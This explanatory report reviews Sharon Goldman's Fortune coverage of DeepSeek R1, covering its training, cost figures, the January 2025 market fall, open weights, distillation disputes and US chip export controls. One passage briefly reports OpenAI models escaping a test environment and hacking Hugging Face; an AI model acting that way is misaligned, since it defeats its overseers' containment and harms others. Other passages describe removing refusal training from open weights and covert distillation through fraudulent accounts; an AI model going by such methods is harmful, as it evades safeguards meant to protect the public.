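# Sharon Goldman's reporting on DeepSeek and the US-China AI race

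## Sharon Goldman and the release of DeepSeek R1

Sharon Goldman is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for the American business magazine Fortune until June 2026. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people outside the industry had heard of, released R1, a free AI model that matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics. A week later US technology shares fell sharply. Goldman wrote that day about what a free model meant for companies that sell theirs. Over the following months she also reported on chips and on Washington, where executives and politicians were citing China's progress in arguments over how to regulate AI.

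Before joining Fortune, Goldman was a senior reporter for two years at VentureBeat, a technology news site, and freelanced for business and trade titles such as CIO.com and Adweek (Roush, 2026, *Fortune's Goldman departing to start new venture*). One of her early pieces for Fortune covered an OpenAI researcher who resigned, saying that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety. She also co-wrote Eye on AI, the magazine's AI newsletter. After leaving Fortune, she founded Ground Level AI, a newsletter and podcast about, in her words, "What happens when AI meets the real world?" (Roush, 2026, *Goldman launches Ground Level AI*). She said on the podcast The Media Copilot that she was moving away from covering model releases. Her DeepSeek reporting began with a model release, but most of it covers how the release affected other people's plans.

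### DeepSeek and its two models

Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In 2023 the fund spun off DeepSeek as a separate company in Hangzhou. Goldman's colleague Gordon (2025) told this history for Fortune in *How a Chinese AI startup with a 'joke of a budget'*. The fund's money mattered because companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models, and most compute comes from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia is the leading maker of these chips. Since 2022 the US has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. DeepSeek trained the models in this story on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made to comply with the first version of those controls.

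In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A model stores what it learns as weights, numbers that determine how it turns input into output. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). In this design, called a "mixture of experts", a routing step picks a few of the model's many sub-networks for each token, so processing a token takes much less computation than the model's full size would suggest.

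R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It builds on V3 by reasoning at length in writing before it answers, checking steps and sometimes abandoning one approach for another. DeepSeek produced this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the score of each attempt determines how its weights change. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, describes the procedure.

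They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. For each problem it generated 16 answers, and a simple program scored them. For mathematics the program compared the final answer with the known one. For code it ran a set of tests. A further reward went to answers that kept the working and the result in their proper places. Nobody graded the working itself, and at this stage the researchers gave the model no human examples of reasoning to copy. Each answer then received an "advantage", which measures how well it did against the other answers to the same problem:

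advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers and the steps that led to them more likely, and the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't distinguish between them. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that comparing answers within a group saves resources by making this second model unnecessary.

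On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts, the score reached 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, however, and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore combined reinforcement learning with more conventional training. The team first trained the model on thousands of readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. They followed this with another round of training on examples, which now included writing and other general tasks. In a final round of reinforcement learning, other models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

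DeepSeek advertised R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". This was accurate for mathematics. In the comparison DeepSeek published in the supplement to the Nature paper, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and well behind on a test of short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek used OpenAI's own scores for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

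### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The company also invited others to distill R1, which means training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models from the Chinese Qwen and American Llama families, using about 800,000 examples, and it released those too.

In her main article on the release, *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, Goldman (2025) called R1 "open-source" and explained that outsiders could access the underlying code and the weights, which "determine how the model processes information". She added that DeepSeek had not released its training data. Most news reports also used "open-source", but "open weights" is more exact. It means that anyone can download, run and modify the weights, often without seeing the training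 data. "Underlying code" was also too broad, because DeepSeek's own list of what it released includes the weights, the code for running the model and samples of the data, but not the full data or the training code.

A programmer with enough hardware could run R1 privately or adapt it to a new task, but could not repeat its training. Outsiders also could not inspect the training data to settle whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, which remains in dispute. However, Fortune (2025) noted on January 28 that DeepSeek had revealed far more about how it trained R1 than OpenAI had about its own reasoning models.

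When OpenAI announced an open model that spring, Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, wrote in Fortune that it would "not be 100% open", since OpenAI would withhold its training data, as Meta and the French company Mistral did. She stated these limits more clearly than in her January article. DeepSeek has continued to release open models, and Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, wrote about its V4 in August 2026.

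### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm about DeepSeek came from a single training cost estimate, which the company had published in December 2024, before it released R1. In the V3 report, DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It made the same calculation for R1 in September 2025.

| Training stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
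|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $5.576 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated plainly that it had left out earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. Because the figure is based on chip-hours, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048-chip cluster DeepSeek used.

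In the final stage of V3's training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning from an early model of the R1 series. That stage took 5,000 chip-hours, whereas R1-Zero alone later took 101,000, so the 5,000 can hardly include the time spent training that early model.

Within those limits, the number holds up. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, which gives the 2.664 million hours in the first row, or about 54 days on its cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of about 2.5 million hours, calculated from the model's size and data using standard formulas. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computation. DeepSeek's figure for hours is therefore better supported than its dollar figure, which depends on the assumed rental price.

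The hours were also low by the standards of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with comparable or worse results, took 30.84 million chip-hours on a better chip, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many. This comparison is much fairer than the one Gordon and others drew with the $100 million or more that OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4, because both figures are in chip-hours.

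Fortune's writers handled the figure with varying care. Gordon correctly described the $5.6 million as the cost of computing power for V3. Greg McKenna, in Nusca's Fortune newsletter *DeepSeek* (2025), wrote that DeepSeek had developed its "new large-language model" in two months for under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of the reported cost of o1, and that the model matched o1. This conflates two models, since the time and cost figures are for V3 but the comparison with o1 applies to R1. Goldman gave no figure in her January 27 article and attributed the claim to DeepSeek, writing that it was "claiming it cost far less to develop", although "develop" is too broad for a sum that excludes the research.

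V3's total and R1's added cost come to about $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" is a fair figure for the final training runs behind R1. McKenna's percentage is less reliable because it compares the cost of renting chips for a final run with a press estimate of what OpenAI spent developing o1. DeepSeek's figure excluded most development costs.

CTV News reported in September 2025 that R1 had cost $294,000 to train, the first estimate of R1's cost that DeepSeek had released. This later figure could be misread in the opposite way, because it covers only turning V3 into R1 and omits preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other chips. That step also depended on the far more expensive training of V3. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (roughly, weights), it saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, but it did see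 gains with larger models, including V3.

### The market fall of January 27, 2025

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW reported was the biggest one-day loss for any company in US history. Shares of the chip company Broadcom fell more than 19%, and the US-listed shares of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell more than 15%. Energy companies such as Constellation, whose investors had been counting on data centers' demand for power, also fell. Some Chinese technology shares rose, including Baidu's, which gained almost 4%, but shares of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fell 7.6%.

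Investors were afraid that if a small company could train a leading model on so few chips, the world would need fewer of them. By that Monday, the V3 report had already been public since December and R1 for a week, and Gordon wrote that investors had "finally" woken up. Many investors also concluded more than the evidence supported. V3's chip-hours showed that a company could train a strong model with far less compute than Meta had used, but not how much compute DeepSeek had needed to develop its methods or how much its rivals would buy once they had copied those methods.

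### Goldman's main articles on the subject

Fortune published five of the articles below in January 2025, one a week before R1 came out. Goldman's articles for Fortune in April and May covered many subjects, but a few dealt with US AI policy and competition with China. In August, Fortune ran her reports on new open models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

| Date | Subject of the article | Case |
|---|---|---|
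| January 13, 2025 | Nvidia attacks President Biden's last export controls on AI chips | Chips |
| January 27, 2025 | What R1 means for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Open weights |
| January 29, 2025 | Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, opposes lifting the ban on chip exports to China | Chips |
| January 30, 2025 | IBM's chief executive presents DeepSeek as proof of his own strategy | Open weights |
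| January 31, 2025 | The investor Reid Hoffman cites DeepSeek as a reason for the US to stay ahead | Competition with China |
| April 1, 2025 | OpenAI's decision to release an open model | Open weights |
| April 15, 2025 | Contradictions in US AI policy after President Trump's deal with Nvidia | Chips |
| May 8, 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns senators against rules that could slow the US down | Competition with China |
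| August 5, 2025 | OpenAI releases its first open model in years | Open weights |
| August 21, 2025 | DeepSeek releases an open rival to GPT-5, adapted to Chinese chips | Open weights, chips |

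## Open weights and the closed AI companies

R1 was awkward for companies that keep their weights private and charge for access. Goldman discussed their position in an article on January 27, 2025. Most of the article's claims come from the five people she quoted. Reuven Cohen is an AI developer and consultant in Toronto. Patrick Moorhead and Daniel Newman are technology analysts. William Falcon heads Lightning AI, whose customers use its software to train and run open models, including DeepSeek's. Vaibhav Srivastav was a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

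All five speakers work in the industry, and Lightning AI and Hugging Face gain when open models spread. Goldman quoted nobody from DeepSeek and no safety researcher. This choice of sources is normal for an article written on the day of a market fall, but it limited the article to the question of who would make money. Still, the speakers' interests don't reliably predict what they said. Srivastav thought OpenAI and Anthropic were not in deep trouble, while Moorhead, who had no open model to sell, said open-source AI was outmaneuvering them. Newman doubted that far fewer chips would be enough.

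Goldman's view was milder than the headline, which called the irony for OpenAI and Anthropic "brutal". She wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone else, that DeepSeek's success did not make the two companies' future "shaky".

### How the predictions turned out

Cohen pointed out the irony that OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research, was now "the most closed in every way possible" while a Chinese company shared its own. Sam Altman more or less conceded this before the end of the month, when he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history".

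DeepSeek's openness may owe more to its position than to principle. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained the incentive at a Fortune conference in July 2025 (Gordon, *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*). She said that a leading company has something valuable to sell, while one that cannot compete at the frontier can still publish its model to show how advanced it is and earn goodwill. If she is right, Chinese companies will become less open as they catch up, and there are signs of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, noted that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

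Moorhead said the closed companies had "momentary advantages" but no "durable moats". He was right about the technology. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure (cited in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Chinese company Moonshot AI then announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on one general index and second on another, although Moonshot said the model trailed the most powerful closed ones.

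Moorhead had listed "time to market" among the advantages that could keep a closed company successful, and a lead of a few months did turn out to be very valuable. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion by the end of March 2025, and Goldman reported that ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from 400 million to 500 million in a month. In July 2026 David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, called the leading closed labs "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", as quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Sacks was complaining about their lobbying, but his description does not suggest that open-source AI has outmaneuvered them.

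Falcon said that if open models proved capable and cheap, "there's a world where companies stop using OpenAI at scale". Many companies have adopted open models since. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story in ChinaTechNews, reports that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere acknowledged building the latest version of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The House committees found that Chinese open models were widely used across the American economy but hard to track.

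By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open model there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Downloads are a weak measure of how many customers the closed companies have lost, because a single copy can serve a company's entire customer base or sit unused. If Sacks is right about revenue, companies have mostly added open models without abandoning the closed ones.

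Srivastav argued that "the real moat is in the application layer", meaning the products that companies build around models. Cursor fits this argument, since Anysphere could run it on a Chinese model and keep its product. But Sacks described a duopoly in revenue from models, so selling models has also remained a good business.

Cohen's remark about Meta has held up best. Meta had spent two years promoting Llama, its family of free models, and Cohen said of the lead in open AI, "This was theirs to lose." On April 10, 2025, Fortune published Goldman's report that some insiders thought Meta's AI research lab was "dying a slow death." That August the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Meta was probably moving away from open source. By November 2026 the House committees had concluded that the US had no open model competitive with China's at the price and performance customers wanted.

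### The distillation dispute

Goldman also wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that there were "indications" DeepSeek had used o1's outputs to "kick-start" R1's reasoning. She repeated this in April. In January she called the practice "reverse engineering", but that term suggests finding out how o1 works internally. "Distillation" is more accurate, because DeepSeek would have needed only o1's answers.

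"Kick-start" is specific enough to check against how DeepSeek trained R1. If DeepSeek used o1's outputs, they were most likely among the worked examples it gave the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without those examples, and it still scored almost as well as R1 on AIME. So even if some examples came from o1, they explain little of R1's ability in mathematics. OpenAI's outputs could also have reached R1 indirectly, because V3 learned from web pages, and DeepSeek acknowledged that some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

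OpenAI began an investigation with its partner Microsoft soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Sacks said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that their reply was as convincing as a publication could be. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but said other labs' replications suggested that the method worked without OpenAI's outputs. The replications do not rule out that DeepSeek used those outputs.

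The evidence became much stronger in 2026, but it concerned later conduct. OpenAI told the House select committee on February 12 that people at DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide their access to its models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these exchanges, or about 1%.

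The prompts in that 1% were well chosen for training a model. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for training. Others had Claude grade answers, so that its scores could guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the accusation for Fortune and included critics who found it hypocritical. Anthropic had agreed the previous year to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

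It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic attributes that progress "in significant part" to distillation. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called the evidence of distillation strong but thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She added that it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so had an incentive to blame copying, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance.

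Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company's new defenses had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. That may soon allow a better test of how much distillation matters. If Chinese models still keep pace, and other US companies' models are as hard to harvest data from, distillation mattered less than Anthropic thinks.

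### OpenAI publishes its weights

Three days after her main article, Goldman (2025) reported in *IBM's CEO touted DeepSeek AI as a validation of his strategy* that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, was delighted with DeepSeek. She quoted only Krishna, but made his interest clear by explaining that IBM had co-founded an alliance to promote open AI and published some of its own models. Krishna argued that models need not stay big and expensive, and said IBM had always thought it "technically and economically infeasible" for one or two very large models to take most of the market.

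Neither argument looks strong now. R1 was cheap to train, but it was a large model, and reinforcement learning had done little for the much smaller models DeepSeek tried. The six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 support Krishna better, but DeepSeek had to train R1 first. If Sacks is right, two companies with very large models now dominate the market's revenue. Goldman raised no objections like these, and days later Fortune ran an opinion piece by Krishna, *IBM CEO* (2025), headlined with the claim that DeepSeek had "proved us right".

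Her April article on OpenAI's change of course is better reporting because she questioned the obvious explanation, that OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told her that OpenAI mainly wanted to reach customers in settings where they could not use ChatGPT. A bank may want to keep its data on its own computers, and a factory may need AI in machines with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, said an open model would let OpenAI serve such customers without relying on another company's model. Rao expected the model to be big, but not big enough to compete with the ones OpenAI sells.

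OpenAI released two models that August, the larger of which could run on a single Nvidia chip. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) explained that the company was still withholding information, including the training data and methods behind its best models. She noted that OpenAI had declined to compare the new models with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. She also cited Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had pointed out that OpenAI used only publicly known components, so it released a useful model without revealing its secrets.

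### The safety case for and against open weights

Goldman came closest to the safety dispute in the April article. She quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who wanted a "balance" between open models, which spread "democratic AI principles", and closed ones, whose safeguards "prevent misuse". Rao told her that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". This single exchange concerns OpenAI's messaging more than the danger of misuse. Her two January articles and the August one do not discuss misuse of open models. She did write about security elsewhere: Fortune lists her early 2025 newsletter on hackers who still found AI models "alarmingly easy to attack".

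The first argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them. OpenAI can close a user's account or correct a fault in a model it hosts. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses that control once it publishes the weights. Safeguards also do not last long, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests in training, and anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. DeepSeek acknowledged this risk for R1.

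The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from a recent model by Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, would cost a few thousand dollars. An American developer had reported in September 2026 that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. However, five months is within the range the UK institute had already found. The difference is that a model that far behind the frontier can now do serious harm.

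Defenders of open weights have a good example from July 2026. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, the safeguards on those models interfered because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran Zhipu's open GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and sent no sensitive data to anyone.

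Both sides can be right, because the dispute is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given model, and that changes as models improve. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and with every release this becomes a stronger argument against publishing them. It gives much less reason to stop American companies from using Chinese models, since an attacker can download those models whether or not Airbnb uses them. The better reason to limit their use, which the House committees also give, is that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss.

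### Washington and Chinese open models

US officials have considered several curbs, most of them more than a year before Kimi K3 or in the months after R1.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Add Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to the companies on it | Officials dropped the idea in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the threat in July 2026. |
| Warn US companies about Chinese labs | Officials dropped the idea in 2025. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. |
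| Make US companies that host Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | The White House considered an executive order in 2025, then dropped it. |
| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | The Commerce Department circulated draft rules in summer 2025. Officials stopped them. |
| Make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models | The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed this by November 2026. |

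Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but still supported open weights, distinguishing ordinary distillation from covert, large-scale extraction, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration's August framework for testing new models does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) noted that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. Listing a company might not achieve much, since Hugging Face could still use Zhipu's GLM 5.2 even though Zhipu is on the list.

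OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a ban, and an unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies propose one every three to five months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation with the administration. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says people should use excellent ones, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a proposal that favors neither group. It would test every model, whatever its origin, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could make access to the US market depend on the results.

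The Chinese government is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Uren doubts that it will stay comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

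## Computing power and chip export controls

### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Investors sold Nvidia's shares on January 27 because they expected cheaper models to need fewer chips. Daniel Newman, an analyst Goldman quoted that day, doubted that prediction. Goldman's colleague Jeremy Kahn explained in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* why demand for chips might grow instead.

Kahn based his main argument on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that when technology let people use a resource more efficiently, they tended to use more of it in total. Kahn thought compute might follow the same pattern. High running costs had kept many businesses from finding uses for AI that paid for themselves, especially with reasoning models like o1, and R1 was far cheaper to run. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Pat Gelsinger,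 who used to run Intel, made the same argument on social media that Monday.

The paradox doesn't always hold. Total compute is the compute per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose a new model needs a tenth of the compute per task and the price falls in proportion. If customers then run five times as many tasks, total compute halves. If they run 30 times as many, it triples. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, a k-fold gain in efficiency changes total compute by a factor of

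k^(ε − 1)

so total use grows only if the elasticity is above 1.

Kahn also gave a reason unrelated to price. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute while answering, so the compute per task can rise even as each step gets cheaper. As an example, he said R1 running on a laptop might take an hour to solve a problem that cloud chips could solve in seconds. His point about speed holds, although only the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would fit on a laptop.

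Spending has risen sharply since then. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Chips and the memory they need are still in short supply. So Newman was right to doubt that the world would need far fewer chips. But the spending doesn't prove Kahn's explanation, because nobody knows what these companies would have spent without DeepSeek, and some of the money is a bet on future customers.

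Goldman also covered demand for computing power, writing about OpenAI's data center project, Stargate, on January 22, 2025, and that March about Nvidia's claim that AI would need more computing power, not less. In May 2026 she and a colleague reported that the chief executive of Cerebras, a chip company whose shares had just doubled on their debut, called demand "not speculative". Nvidia and Cerebras both sell chips, so they were unlikely to say otherwise. In June Fortune ran her article on how the industry, after years of pursuing bigger models, was now "chasing efficiency". Demand could remain strong despite this shift, because companies have the most reason to use computing power efficiently when it is scarce, and if Jevons was right, greater efficiency may lead them to use more of it.

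### Helen Toner's argument for keeping the controls

If compute still matters, so does who can buy chips. Some critics of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip* (Goldman, 2025), published on January 29, reported the views of Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

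Goldman wrote that DeepSeek had bought its Nvidia chips while the 2022 controls still allowed them. The Biden administration banned those chips in 2023, "but DeepSeek already had them". This is the most useful fact in the article because it means that R1 showed what a Chinese company could do under the first version of the controls, not under the stricter rules in force when R1 came out.

Toner told Goldman that revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China, though she had "mixed feelings" about them and called it an "open question" whether they were wise in the first place. She favored keeping them because repeal would not undo the harm they had already done to US interests. The controls had alerted China to the strategic importance of chips and given companies around the world a reason to avoid American components.

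If most of the costs of the export controls are in the past, the US should compare only the future benefits with the future costs, and the controls look better than they did in 2022. This reasoning differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a bad plan because they have already spent money on it. The argument gets weaker if the costs keep growing, for instance because every year without Nvidia gives Chinese chipmakers another year of guaranteed customers.

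Goldman described Toner's view as similar to that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published an essay the same day. They agreed on what to do, but Amodei had none of Toner's doubts. He wrote that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" and that companies in democracies needed better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Goldman did not mention Amodei's commercial interest. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, which buys a great deal of compute that could cost more if Chinese companies were free to bid for the same chips.

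Toner rejected the popular comparison of R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that beat the US into orbit in 1957, and called DeepSeek "a fast follower, not leading the pack". That description has held up well. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) noted that DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the best American models. The UK institute's later estimate for open models was similar.

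### Why both sides claimed R1 as evidence

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, made the opposing case that "scarcity fosters innovation". It argued that American companies could solve problems by adding chips, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to do more with less, so the controls may have sped up Chinese progress. Brookings added that Chinese companies could get around the controls by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in other countries, and that the controls reduced American companies' sales.

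A day later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) conceded that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but pointed out that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better by giving up 90% of their compute. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang, as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

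R1 could not settle this, because it showed only what DeepSeek did with few chips. The two sides also disagreed about efficiency. Brookings saw it as a substitute for chips, while the foundation thought it made chips more valuable, just as oil reserves would be more valuable if cars went ten times as far on a tank. If an American company has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, and both adopt a method that doubles what they get from each chip, the American company is still ahead by a factor of ten. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore did little to defeat the controls if their aim is to preserve a lead, particularly since DeepSeek published its methods. Efficiency is a much bigger problem if the aim is to stop China from ever building a model with some dangerous ability, because it lowers the number of chips China needs.

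The foundation considered the controls fully in effect from October 2023, when the rules first covered the H800, roughly an H100 with slower connections between chips. New generations of chips take two to three years to develop and ship, and Chinese companies could use their stockpiles in the meantime. The controls should therefore have begun to hurt Chinese companies seriously between about 2025 and 2027, as the stockpiles aged and American companies moved on to better chips.

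Some people doubted that DeepSeek had used only legal chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 H100s. Kahn observed that, if so, the fault lay with enforcement rather than the policy. V3's published chip-hours are plausible, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips for the final training run, but it could have used them for research.

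Chinese companies were short of compute by 2026, but their best models were only months behind American ones. That seems to count against the foundation's prediction of a "compounding" American lead in hardware, if hardware decides who has the best models. It is hard to be sure because the US changed its export rules several times between the prediction and 2026.

### How Nvidia won over Trump

Toner had told Goldman it was "possible" that Nvidia would use DeepSeek's success to persuade Trump to revoke the controls. Nvidia was already lobbying in public. On January 13, Goldman had covered the company's criticism of Biden's last major chip rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips. Trump's administration rescinded that rule on May 13, two days before companies had to comply, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026).

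| Date | US policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Nvidia designs the H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, which cover the H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 for China |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on the H20 | Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion charge |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases |
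| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, for a 25% payment, with case-by-case review | Beijing limits imports |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Nvidia confirms it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

DeepSeek's success at first hurt Nvidia's position by leading the administration to consider restricting its H20 chip, Goldman (2025) reported on April 15 in *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and the White House reportedly paused the plan. Within days the policy changed again, and Nvidia announced the $5.5 billion charge. Meanwhile Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, was calling for "strict and simple export controls". Patrick Moorhead told Goldman that the administration was "sending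 mixed signals, depending on the day or the time of the day".

That was almost literally true of her own article. She added the news of the charge, but a later paragraph still contrasts Kratsios's speech with a White House "abandoning its plans" to restrict the H20. Her main claim, that the policy was contradictory, did not need updating. The administration reversed its policy again three months later.

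Gordon (2025) explained the reversal in the Fortune article *U.S.-China chip war*. China had cut off exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and defense companies need, and Washington wanted the exports to resume. Officials also had a new argument for selling chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Gordon that decisions based on "political whim" were ruinous for export controls.

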